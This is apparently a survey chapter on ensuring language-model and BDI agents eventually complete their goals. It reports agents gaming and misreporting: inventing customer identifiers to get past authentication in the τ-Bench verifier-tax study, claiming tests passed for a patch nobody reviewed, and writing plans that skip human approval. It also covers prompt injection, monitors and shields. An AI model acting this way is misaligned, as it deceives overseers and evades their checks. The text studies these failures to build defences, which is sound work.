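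Suppose an agent has a goal with two plans of one action each. Without failure handling, it picks one plan, which succeeds or fails, so there are two successful paths and two failed ones. With failure handling, it can try the other plan if the first fails, which adds two successful paths. There are still two failed paths, because both plans can fail in either order.

Now put a layer on top. The new goal also has two plans, but each consists of an action, a subgoal, an action, a subgoal and a final action, where every subgoal is a copy of the small goal. With failure handling, each subgoal has 4 successful and 2 failed paths. A plan succeeds if both subgoals do, in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail at any of its five steps:

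- at the first action, in 1 way
- at the first subgoal, in 2 ways
- at the second action, in 4 ways, one for each success of the first subgoal
- at the second subgoal, in 4 × 2 = 8 ways
- at the final action, in 16 ways

That makes 31 failed paths for each plan. The top goal succeeds if the first plan succeeds (2 × 16 paths), or if it fails and the other succeeds (2 × 31 × 16 paths), which gives 1,024 successful paths. The top goal fails if both plans fail, which gives 2 × 31 × 31 = 1,922 failed paths.

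| Layers of goals | Paths without failure handling | Paths with failure handling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 successful, 2 failed | 4 successful, 2 failed |
| 2 | 8 successful, 26 failed | 1,024 successful, 1,922 failed |
| 3 | 128 successful, 614 failed | about 6.3 trillion successful, 18.2 trillion failed |

The numbers grow so fast because failure handling joins paths together. Each way one plan can fail may be followed by any way the other can succeed or fail, so the counts multiply, and they multiply again at each layer. The program in the last row is still small, with 62 actions across all its plans, but covering all its paths at a million tests a second would take more than nine months.

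Most of these paths involve many failures, so a tester might start with the more likely paths, which have few. Of the 2,946 paths in the second row, only 80 have at most one failed action, and the goal succeeds on all of them. Another 346 have exactly two failed actions, and the goal fails on 98 of those. A test suite that never made more than one action fail would pass and miss all 98.

Failure handling makes an agent much harder to test because it adds ways to fail, but it also makes the agent much more reliable. Winikoff and Cranefield calculate the chance of failure for a larger program with four layers, three plans for each goal and three subgoals in each plan. If every action has a 5% chance of failing, the top goal fails 98% of the time without failure handling and 0.86% of the time with it.

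Failure handling gives less protection when a goal has no applicable plan. Suppose there is also a 5% chance, each time the agent looks for a plan, that none of the remaining ones applies. The top goal then fails 16.5% of the time, even with failure handling.

The path counts leave out this possibility because they assume that every goal has the same number of applicable plans. They also assume that the agent never tries the same plan twice. If it could retry a plan, as with the one-line recovery plan in Jason, there would be infinitely many paths. Real programs are less regular than these trees, so how the counts grow matters more than their exact values.

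### What a passed test leaves open

A passed test shows that the agent reached its goal on one run, but an eventually-property has to hold on every run. The parcel robot passes any test in which the door stays open. Testing each path once isn't always enough, because the agent can take the same steps with different values. In the auction program of the previous section, for example, top bids of 200 and 210 could lead to different results.

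A test that ends without the goal being achieved is also inconclusive. In practice, every test of an eventually-property has a time limit, often chosen with little care. If the goal does fail within the limit, the tester still has to decide whether the agent was wrong. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic agent that correctly fails to route cars to their destination because an accident has blocked a bridge.

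### Deadline monitors

A monitor is a program that observes the agent as it runs and raises an alarm when the agent violates a requirement. It can never refute ◇p from the run so far, but it can refute a version with a deadline, which requires p to be true at one or more of the times m, m + k, m + 2k and so on up to n. If p is false at every check, the requirement has failed for good, because the deadline makes it a safety property.

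The interval k matters if p can be true for only a short time. A monitor that checks every ten minutes could miss a door that opens for one minute, but it would still detect B d, because the robot keeps that belief once it forms.

Choosing n is harder. Suppose the robot receives a parcel at 17:00, the front door shuts at 17:30, and the caretaker opens it again at 07:00. If the robot waits, it delivers the parcel shortly after 07:00. With a deadline of 21:00, the monitor raises an alarm every time this happens. The robot has missed the deadline, but this isn't a liveness failure because it will still deliver the parcel. After a few such evenings, the staff may start to ignore the alarms.

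A deadline of 08:00 avoids the false alarm, but detection is slow. If the robot's program behaves like version B, it drops the goal at 17:30 and the monitor reports nothing for more than fourteen hours. The developer can detect the drop as soon as it happens by also monitoring formula (4), which needs no deadline. Version A keeps its goal without pursuing it, so monitoring formula (4) would not reveal its failure, and the monitor can report it only when the deadline passes.

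DALI, an agent language based on logic programming, lets an agent check such timed conditions on itself while it runs. The agent can also react to a failed check by trying again if the deadline has passed without success and the goal is still possible. This helps in version B because the retry restores the lost goal, and the robot can deliver if the door is open by then. It doesn't help in version A, because the robot already has the goal and trying again leads to the same plan with the same false guard.

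The rule also needs a reliable test of whether a goal is still possible, which is the same difficulty that single-minded agents have.

An alarm gives the developer less information than a lasso, because it doesn't identify the guard or step responsible. Jensen mentions a similar difficulty with a framework that detects failures in agent programs at run time. Its designers, Koeman and colleagues, say locating the failures needs more work.

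### Choosing actions so that the goal is reached

A program can try to avoid a failure, rather than just report it, by taking the requirement into account when choosing its next step. Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss proposed this in 2024 for behavioral programming, which builds a program from separate modules, often one for each requirement. At every step, each module can request some events and block others, and a central mechanism picks an event that some module requests and none blocks. Blocking is enough to enforce safety requirements, but it can't make a required event happen.

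They therefore let a module mark a state as "must finish", meaning that the module still has work to complete. The mechanism then has to choose events so that no module is left with unfinished work forever. One of their two designs treats this choice as a decision problem with probabilities, which allows reinforcement learning to be used on larger programs. The guarantee is success with probability one, as for version C when a shut door has a fixed chance of reopening.

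In the book-buying agent, such a mechanism would choose to pay once both books are in the cart, because going back to the main page leaves no way to finish. But it can only choose among events that the modules request. In s2, version A has no events to choose from, so the developer would still have to add the side entrance.

A shield also sits between the agent and its surroundings, and it blocks or replaces any action that would break a rule. A standard shield enforces only safety properties, so a shield around an AgentSpeak agent could stop the robot from entering a flat uninvited but could not make it complete a delivery.

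A shield could even cause a liveness failure. Suppose the robot's only plan takes it through a corridor, and the shield replaces that move with a no-op whenever it detects a person there. If the corridor is never empty, the robot tries the same move forever and the shield blocks it each time. The parcel stays in the van even though both components work as designed. A developer who adds a shield to a verified agent therefore has to check the eventually-properties again with the shield in place.

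A shield can still help with liveness if the developer knows which states are traps. Entering a trap is a finite event, so avoiding traps is a safety property that a shield can enforce. For the book-buying agent, the shield would prevent it from leaving the cart page without paying when every book it still has to buy is in the cart. The agent would then stay where it could pay, and weak fairness would ensure that it eventually paid.

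## Agents built on language models

In an agent built on a language model, a program called the wrapper sends the model an instruction and a transcript of what has happened so far. The model writes the next action as text, and the wrapper carries it out, adds the result to the transcript and calls the model again. ReAct, a common pattern of this kind, alternates between reasoning, acting and observing. The agents in the earlier sections instead keep their goals, beliefs and plans as separate data, and an interpreter processes them by fixed rules.

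Suppose an agent built on a language model has a parcel to deliver. Its goal is a sentence in the instructions, and its belief that the door is shut is another sentence further down. A checker can't look up G d or B d, because neither is an entry in a list. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify-Backtrack Loop* that a ReAct transcript records what happened but doesn't specify which intermediate goal is active, or where planning should resume after repeated failure. This also makes a silent drop harder to locate. Version B of the parcel robot lost its goal at one arrow, s2→s3, but a language model can stop acting on a sentence in its instructions without any step that deletes it.

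The model also samples its next step from a probability distribution, so the same transcript can lead to different actions. This randomness doesn't guarantee that the agent will eventually escape a loop. Version C delivers with probability 1 if the shut door has the same chance of reopening at every step, but an agent that keeps repeating a failed action may not have a constant chance of trying something else, because each repetition changes the transcript. Suppose that chance is 1/2 after the first failure, 1/4 after the second, 1/8 after the third, and so on. The probability that the agent never tries anything else is then 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29%. The transcript also grows with every step, so a search for repeated states wouldn't find this loop.

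Finally, an agent's statement that it has finished is generated text and doesn't prove that it has achieved the goal. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One agent returns a patch and says that the tests passed. A second agent reviews a patch with the same filename, but the code has changed in the meantime. The transcript looks coherent, yet nobody has reviewed the patch the first agent submitted.

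A developer can still check what surrounds the model, such as a workflow graph that fixes the order of steps, a plan the model writes before acting, or a log of events.

### Checking the workflow graph

In many agent frameworks, the developer lays out the work as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and the arrows show which steps can follow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph automatically from the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. The developer doesn't have to write a separate formal model, which would take about 60 lines of Promela for a small email workflow.

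Agentproof's main test for stuck workflows uses two searches. One goes forwards from the entry and finds every node the workflow can reach. The other goes backwards from the exits and finds every node that can reach an exit. If a node is in the first set but not the second, the workflow can reach it but can't finish from there. The tool also looks for dead ends, which are non-exit nodes with no outgoing arrow, and returns a path to any it finds.

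In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Agentproof returns the path from the start through the classifier, the router and the normal-priority handler to the unconnected drafting step. A test that used only urgent emails would miss the fault.

Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, deliberately including common mistakes. Five had structural defects. Two of these had dead ends, and in a third, a brainstorming workflow, the agents took turns forever and could never reach the exit. The other two had mislabelled arrows and a missing tool declaration, which aren't liveness faults. A further check found that ten of the 18 had no human approval step. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, but the 18 workflows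 had only 5 to 12 nodes each. Xavier and colleagues caution that these results show what the tool can detect, not how common such defects are in deployed systems.

The exit test is the requirement AG EF p from the section on writing requirements, with "the workflow has reached an exit" as p. Like Conner and colleagues' similar search for traps in robot supervisors, it can pass a system that never finishes. Suppose a workflow drafts a report, reviews it, and then either exits or sends it back for redrafting. The workflow passes because every node can reach the exit, but the model could reject every draft. Xavier and colleagues prove that in a graph without dead ends, every maximal trace ends at an exit, but they define traces as finite, so their proof doesn't rule out endless redrafting.

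Agentproof also treats every conditional arrow as one the workflow could take. This is cautious for rules that forbid something, because the tool checks more paths than can occur. But it makes the exit test less strict, because a node with an arrow to the exit passes even if the arrow's condition can never be true.

Xavier and colleagues limit the tool's small language for temporal rules to safety properties. One form, "if a happens, b must follow", resembles a liveness requirement, but by their definition the workflow violates it only if a happens again before b. A workflow could draft an email once, never have anyone review it, and end without a violation. Another form requires b within a fixed number of steps, which works like the deadline monitors of the previous section.

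### Checking a generated plan

An agent that decides each step as it goes has no complete graph to extract. But some agents write their whole plan before they act. One is CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. In CaMeL, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts information from untrusted text such as emails. CaMeL checks each tool call just before it happens, based on where its arguments came from. These checks can enforce rules about a single call, but not a rule that something must happen later.

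*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the plan runs. The tool turns the plan into a transition system whose states are points in the program, each labelled with the tool call made there and whether the arguments come from a trusted source. The model checker nuXmv then tests the system against rules in CTL. If a rule fails, the tool turns the counterexample into feedback in plain English, and the language model rewrites the plan. This continues until the plan passes or the agent runs out of attempts.

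For their main experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues imagined a security agent that investigates alerts and can isolate a compromised computer from the network. They wrote seven rules and a safe plan, then made seven faulty versions of the plan, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven faulty plans and accepted the safe one. The baseline, a simplified version of CaMeL that tracked only untrusted data, rejected one of the faulty plans.

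| Rule | What the faulty plan does | Baseline catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the host before isolating it | Isolates the host first | no |
| Get human approval before a drastic action | Isolates the host without approval | no |
| Isolate the host eventually | Never isolates it | no |
| Resolve or escalate every ticket eventually | Opens a ticket and leaves it open | no |
| Don't isolate the host in the step after scanning attachments | Isolates it in that step | no |
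| Open a ticket before a drastic action | Acts before opening one | no |
| Never block an untrusted network address | Blocks an address that came from a model's output | yes |

The third and fourth rules are the "eventually" requirements. Nikolaou and colleagues designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express and expected CaMeL to miss most of the violations. The result therefore shows which kinds of rule each system can check, not how often agents write faulty plans.

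Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote plans in response to misleading requests, such as one to skip approval because time was short. CaMeLoT caught the faulty plans in all four tests, and the baseline caught none. In one test, the plan created a ticket and left it open for the day shift. In another, the plan treated the alert as a false alarm and never isolated the host.

That second plan is wrong only if the alert is real. The rule AF(isolate host) also rejects an agent that investigates properly and finds a false alarm. The ticket rule is better here because it accepts either resolution or escalation, as formula (5) accepts either a delivery or an honest report. The first rule has a similar problem because it uses strong "until", which fails if the agent never confirms the host, even if it never isolates anything. Weak "until" would express the intended order without requiring a confirmation.

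The safe plan is a sequence of eight tool calls with no loops or branches, so checking that a call eventually occurs only requires checking that it is in the plan. For plans with loops, CaMeLoT ignores the loop's condition and treats repeating or leaving the loop as a free choice. Without a bound or a fairness assumption, the model then contains a run that repeats the loop forever, and any requirement that depends on leaving the loop fails. CaMeL doesn't allow arbitrary `while` loops, so the actual program often can't produce this run. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that their treatment of loops may block some safe plans.

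A plan that passes CaMeLoT's check can still fail when it runs. CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes, so a call to `resolve_incident` satisfies the ticket rule even if the tool returns an error and the incident stays open. CaMeL may also stop a plan partway because of information available only at run time, such as who can read a file. If the agent has already opened a ticket by then, the ticket stays open even though the plan satisfied the rule. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 tool-using tasks, nine tasks succeeded only under CaMeLoT's check and seven only under CaMeL's. Nikolaou and colleagues attribute most of these differences to CaMeL blocking plans because of run-time information.

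CaMeLoT can also derive requirements from the user's request. A language model chooses from ten fixed forms, such as "a must eventually happen" or "a must eventually lead to b", and ordinary code translates the choice into CTL. CaMeLoT identified exactly the required actions in 85 of 97 AgentDojo tasks. If it misses a required action, no rule will detect a plan that omits that action.

The forms can also be too weak. One user asked the agent to check recent transactions and update the password if anything looked suspicious. The tool translated this into a requirement that an update still be possible after the check. The transition system leaves out branch conditions, so a plan with the update on one branch meets this requirement even if that branch's condition can never be true.

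### Requiring evidence for every step

LoopSkill, a control system for coding agents, checks claims of progress while the agents work. Only one program, the gateway, can change a task's official status. When a coding agent reports that it has finished, the report must refer to the current task and the exact patch, which the gateway identifies by a digest, a short code computed from the file's contents. A second agent then reviews the same patch. The final acknowledgement also requires confirmation that the timer that keeps the agents working has stopped. If any of this evidence doesn't match, the gateway rejects the step and should leave the status unchanged.

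Zhao and colleagues compared three arrangements on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues. Each had 30 minutes per task. Hidden tests then determined whether the patch worked:

- An ordinary coding agent succeeded on 14 of 20 tasks.
- A coding agent with a separate reviewer succeeded on 11 of 19.
- LoopSkill succeeded on 7 of 19, and none of those 19 workflows reached the final acknowledgement.

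The second and third arrangements each had one run without a valid score. Seven LoopSkill runs produced a correct patch that the system never recognised as finished. This error is the opposite of a false claim of completion, but it also leaves the task open.

Eight of the 19 workflows stopped because a report or patch broke the gateway's format or identity rules. Six failed during task setup, three used up their allowed repairs while still waiting for an acknowledgement, and two broke other rules. In many of these cases, the language model had to copy identifiers or choose the right digest from several, and a small mistake could block a good patch. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving such details to ordinary code so that the model handles only the programming task.

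The LoopSkill paper acknowledges that a control system that rejected every request would prevent invalid progress but be useless, like the delivery robot that obeys every prohibition by never leaving its charging point. The experiment did not measure how often LoopSkill would accept a false claim, so it shows the downside of the stricter checks but not their benefit.

Zhao and colleagues call the study exploratory. They had planned 140 runs but cut the number to 60 after seeing interim results. Of the 18 tasks with valid scores for both LoopSkill and the agent with a reviewer, the two had the same result on 14, and only the agent with a reviewer succeeded on the other four. An exact test gives p = 0.125, which is weak evidence of a difference. The failure to finish any workflow doesn't depend on that comparison, but it applies only to one version of the system and a 30-minute limit.

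### How often agents loop, abandon tasks or claim false success

Looping, abandonment and false claims are easy to confuse in published results, because benchmarks often report only whether the agent completed the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for language-model agents. The clearest case of looping in the review comes from a study of the "verifier tax" on τ-Bench, where agents use tools to handle customers' requests under fixed policies. A monitor blocked up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

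The main cause was that agents invented customer identifiers to get past authentication. The monitor blocked each invented identifier, the agent invented another, and the task was stuck in a loop of failures. This resembles the shield that keeps sending the parcel robot back from an occupied corridor, except that the agent tries a new violation each time. The remaining tasks, more than 95% in those settings, include every kind of failure, not only loops. The study used two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and no independent group has replicated it. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low.

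They also hypothesize that a model may make more mistakes after a refusal because it rarely saw transcripts with one in the middle during training. Each mistake would then lead to another block and an even less familiar transcript.

Nikolaou and colleagues report that on 22 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, the plan passed the checks of both CaMeL and CaMeLoT but didn't do what the user wanted. They expect a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 to do better. The 22 cases include wrong actions as well as missing ones, so they give only an upper limit on how often the agent dropped part of a task that both systems allowed.

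The LoopSkill experiment similarly puts an upper bound on the rate of false completion claims. Six of the ordinary agent's 20 patches failed the hidden tests, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of these the agent had presented as finished, so the rate could be anywhere from zero to 30%. To measure it, they would have had to record each agent's final statement alongside the test result.

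### Goal stacks around a language model

One remedy is to store the goal as data again, outside the transcript. Liu and colleagues' Verify-Backtrack Loop does this by adding an explicit goal stack to ReAct. The user's request is at the bottom of the stack, and the agent's current goal is at the top. In a household task, for example, the stack might contain, from bottom to top, "put a clean mug on the table", "clean the mug" and "find the mug".

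The controller checks the goal on top of the stack when it becomes active, after a failure, and after an important change in the environment. The language model must determine whether the goal still serves the original task and whether the agent can pursue it now. The controller then applies a fixed operation to the stack. It removes a completed goal. If a goal is useful but not yet feasible, the controller puts the missing prerequisite on top. If the goal no longer serves the task, the controller returns to the goal below.

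After several failures in a row, the model must also choose one of four causes:

| Cause | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| A prerequisite is missing | Adds it to the stack |
| The task has the wrong subgoals | Returns to the goal below |
| The failure is temporary | Tries again, up to a limit |
| The current approach can't work | Marks it as failed and returns to the goal below |

This resembles Sardina and Padgham's soda example, in which the agent gives up on buying soda but keeps the goal of quenching her thirst. Here, however, a language model rather than a stored guard evaluates whether a goal is useful or feasible.

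Liu and colleagues tested the method with three language models on AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps), ALFWorld (household tasks in text) and ScienceWorld (scientific procedures). Its success rate was higher than ReAct's in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 22.07 percentage points on AppWorld, 14.21 on ScienceWorld and 10.45 on ALFWorld. But the stack helped only when used with both the regular checks and the diagnosis of failures. Removing either one lowered performance, in several settings to below that of ReAct without a stack.

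With an explicit stack, a developer can again check some of the earlier requirements. In Liu and colleagues' algorithm, returning to an earlier goal never removes the user's original request. The controller therefore satisfies a version of formula (4), because it keeps the original goal until the model judges it achieved or the agent runs out of steps. If the steps run out, the goal is still on the stack, so the failure is visible.

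The language model that chooses the actions also judges whether a goal is complete, and this judgement is the weak point. If the model wrongly judges a goal complete, the controller removes it, just as a BDI agent drops a goal that it falsely believes it has achieved. The limits on steps, retries and stack changes ensure that the agent stops, but it may stop without achieving the goal.

### Independent completion checks

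A developer can use a separate check instead of relying on the agent's own judgement. The LoopSkill experiment used hidden tests for this. They ran on a fixed copy of the patch after the agent had lost write access, and their results did not depend on anything the agents had said about it. Such tests suit software repairs, where the requirement can be written as a program, but many other tasks have no equivalent.

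A second language model can check an agent's work in more situations, but less reliably. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which one model criticised household-robot plans and the planner revised them. The critic found up to 90% of the errors, depending on the model. It checked only plans, which is easier than checking that a robot has carried one out. In the LoopSkill experiment, the agent with a reviewer produced fewer correct patches than the ordinary agent, but the sample was small and the review had to fit within the same 30 minutes.

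A wrapper can also help the agent continue after a blocked action. Agent-C, another system in the review by Dantas and colleagues, replaces an action that breaks a rule with an allowed one. With GPT-5, it increased compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The verifier tax therefore isn't inevitable, and offering the agent an alternative action may be part of how to avoid it.

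### Safety and liveness in recent research

The review by Dantas and colleagues suggests that safety gets most of the attention, though they set out to survey safety guarantees. Their comparison of seven leading systems covers the order of actions, personal data, tool use, credentials, interactions between agents, and attacks, but has no category for finishing the task. Their main measure of enforcement does count completion, since it is the share of tasks completed both safely and correctly. Of their ten open problems, the closest to liveness are the verifier tax and the lack of systems that can find a safe alternative after blocking an action.

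This isn't a fair count of research on liveness and may miss relevant work, because three of the eight main search queries contained "safety" and none contained "liveness" or "termination". Dantas and colleagues also use "safety property" for any temporal-logic formula about a plan, which can include a requirement that something eventually happens. They assume that plans are finite, so a plan that ends without p ever holding violates ◇p. This assumption makes the requirement easier to check but excludes agents that never stop.

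### Does the guarantee cover the agent or only the wrapper?

Supporters of these methods argue that temporal specifications carry over well to these agents. CaMeLoT checks the same plan that the agent then runs, and Agentproof searches every path in the graph, including those that no test has tried. A developer can treat the language model as a component that may return any answer, much as AJPF treats the robot's sensors, so that the result holds whatever answer it returns.

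Critics reply that such a guarantee covers only the wrapper around the model. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that their tool checks the workflow's structure and proves nothing about the content of the model's output. Dantas and colleagues add that static methods need a fixed graph, while most deployed agents choose their steps as they go. The specification may also be wrong. On a benchmark of planning problems, GPT-4o wrote formally valid descriptions 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These figures are for older models and a planning language, not for temporal rules, but they show that a valid formula can express the wrong requirement.

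The critics' point matters more for liveness than for safety, because a wrapper, like a shield, can block an action but can't make the model produce the one that would complete the task. A developer can sometimes prove that a BDI agent will act, even though its sensors may report anything, because the code specifies how the agent responds. If the response may also be anything, the requirement that the agent eventually succeeds will nearly always fail.

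The wrapper can still guarantee that a task never fails without a report. Suppose it gives the model five attempts to deliver a parcel, with a time limit on each, and accepts only the recipient's signature as proof of delivery. After the fifth failure, the wrapper's own code reports the undelivered parcel to the depot. If that code works, every run ends with a signature or a report, and a model checker can confirm this without any assumption about the model. The guarantee doesn't cover how well the agent uses its attempts, so it would hold even if the agent spent all five at a shut front door and never tried the side entrance.
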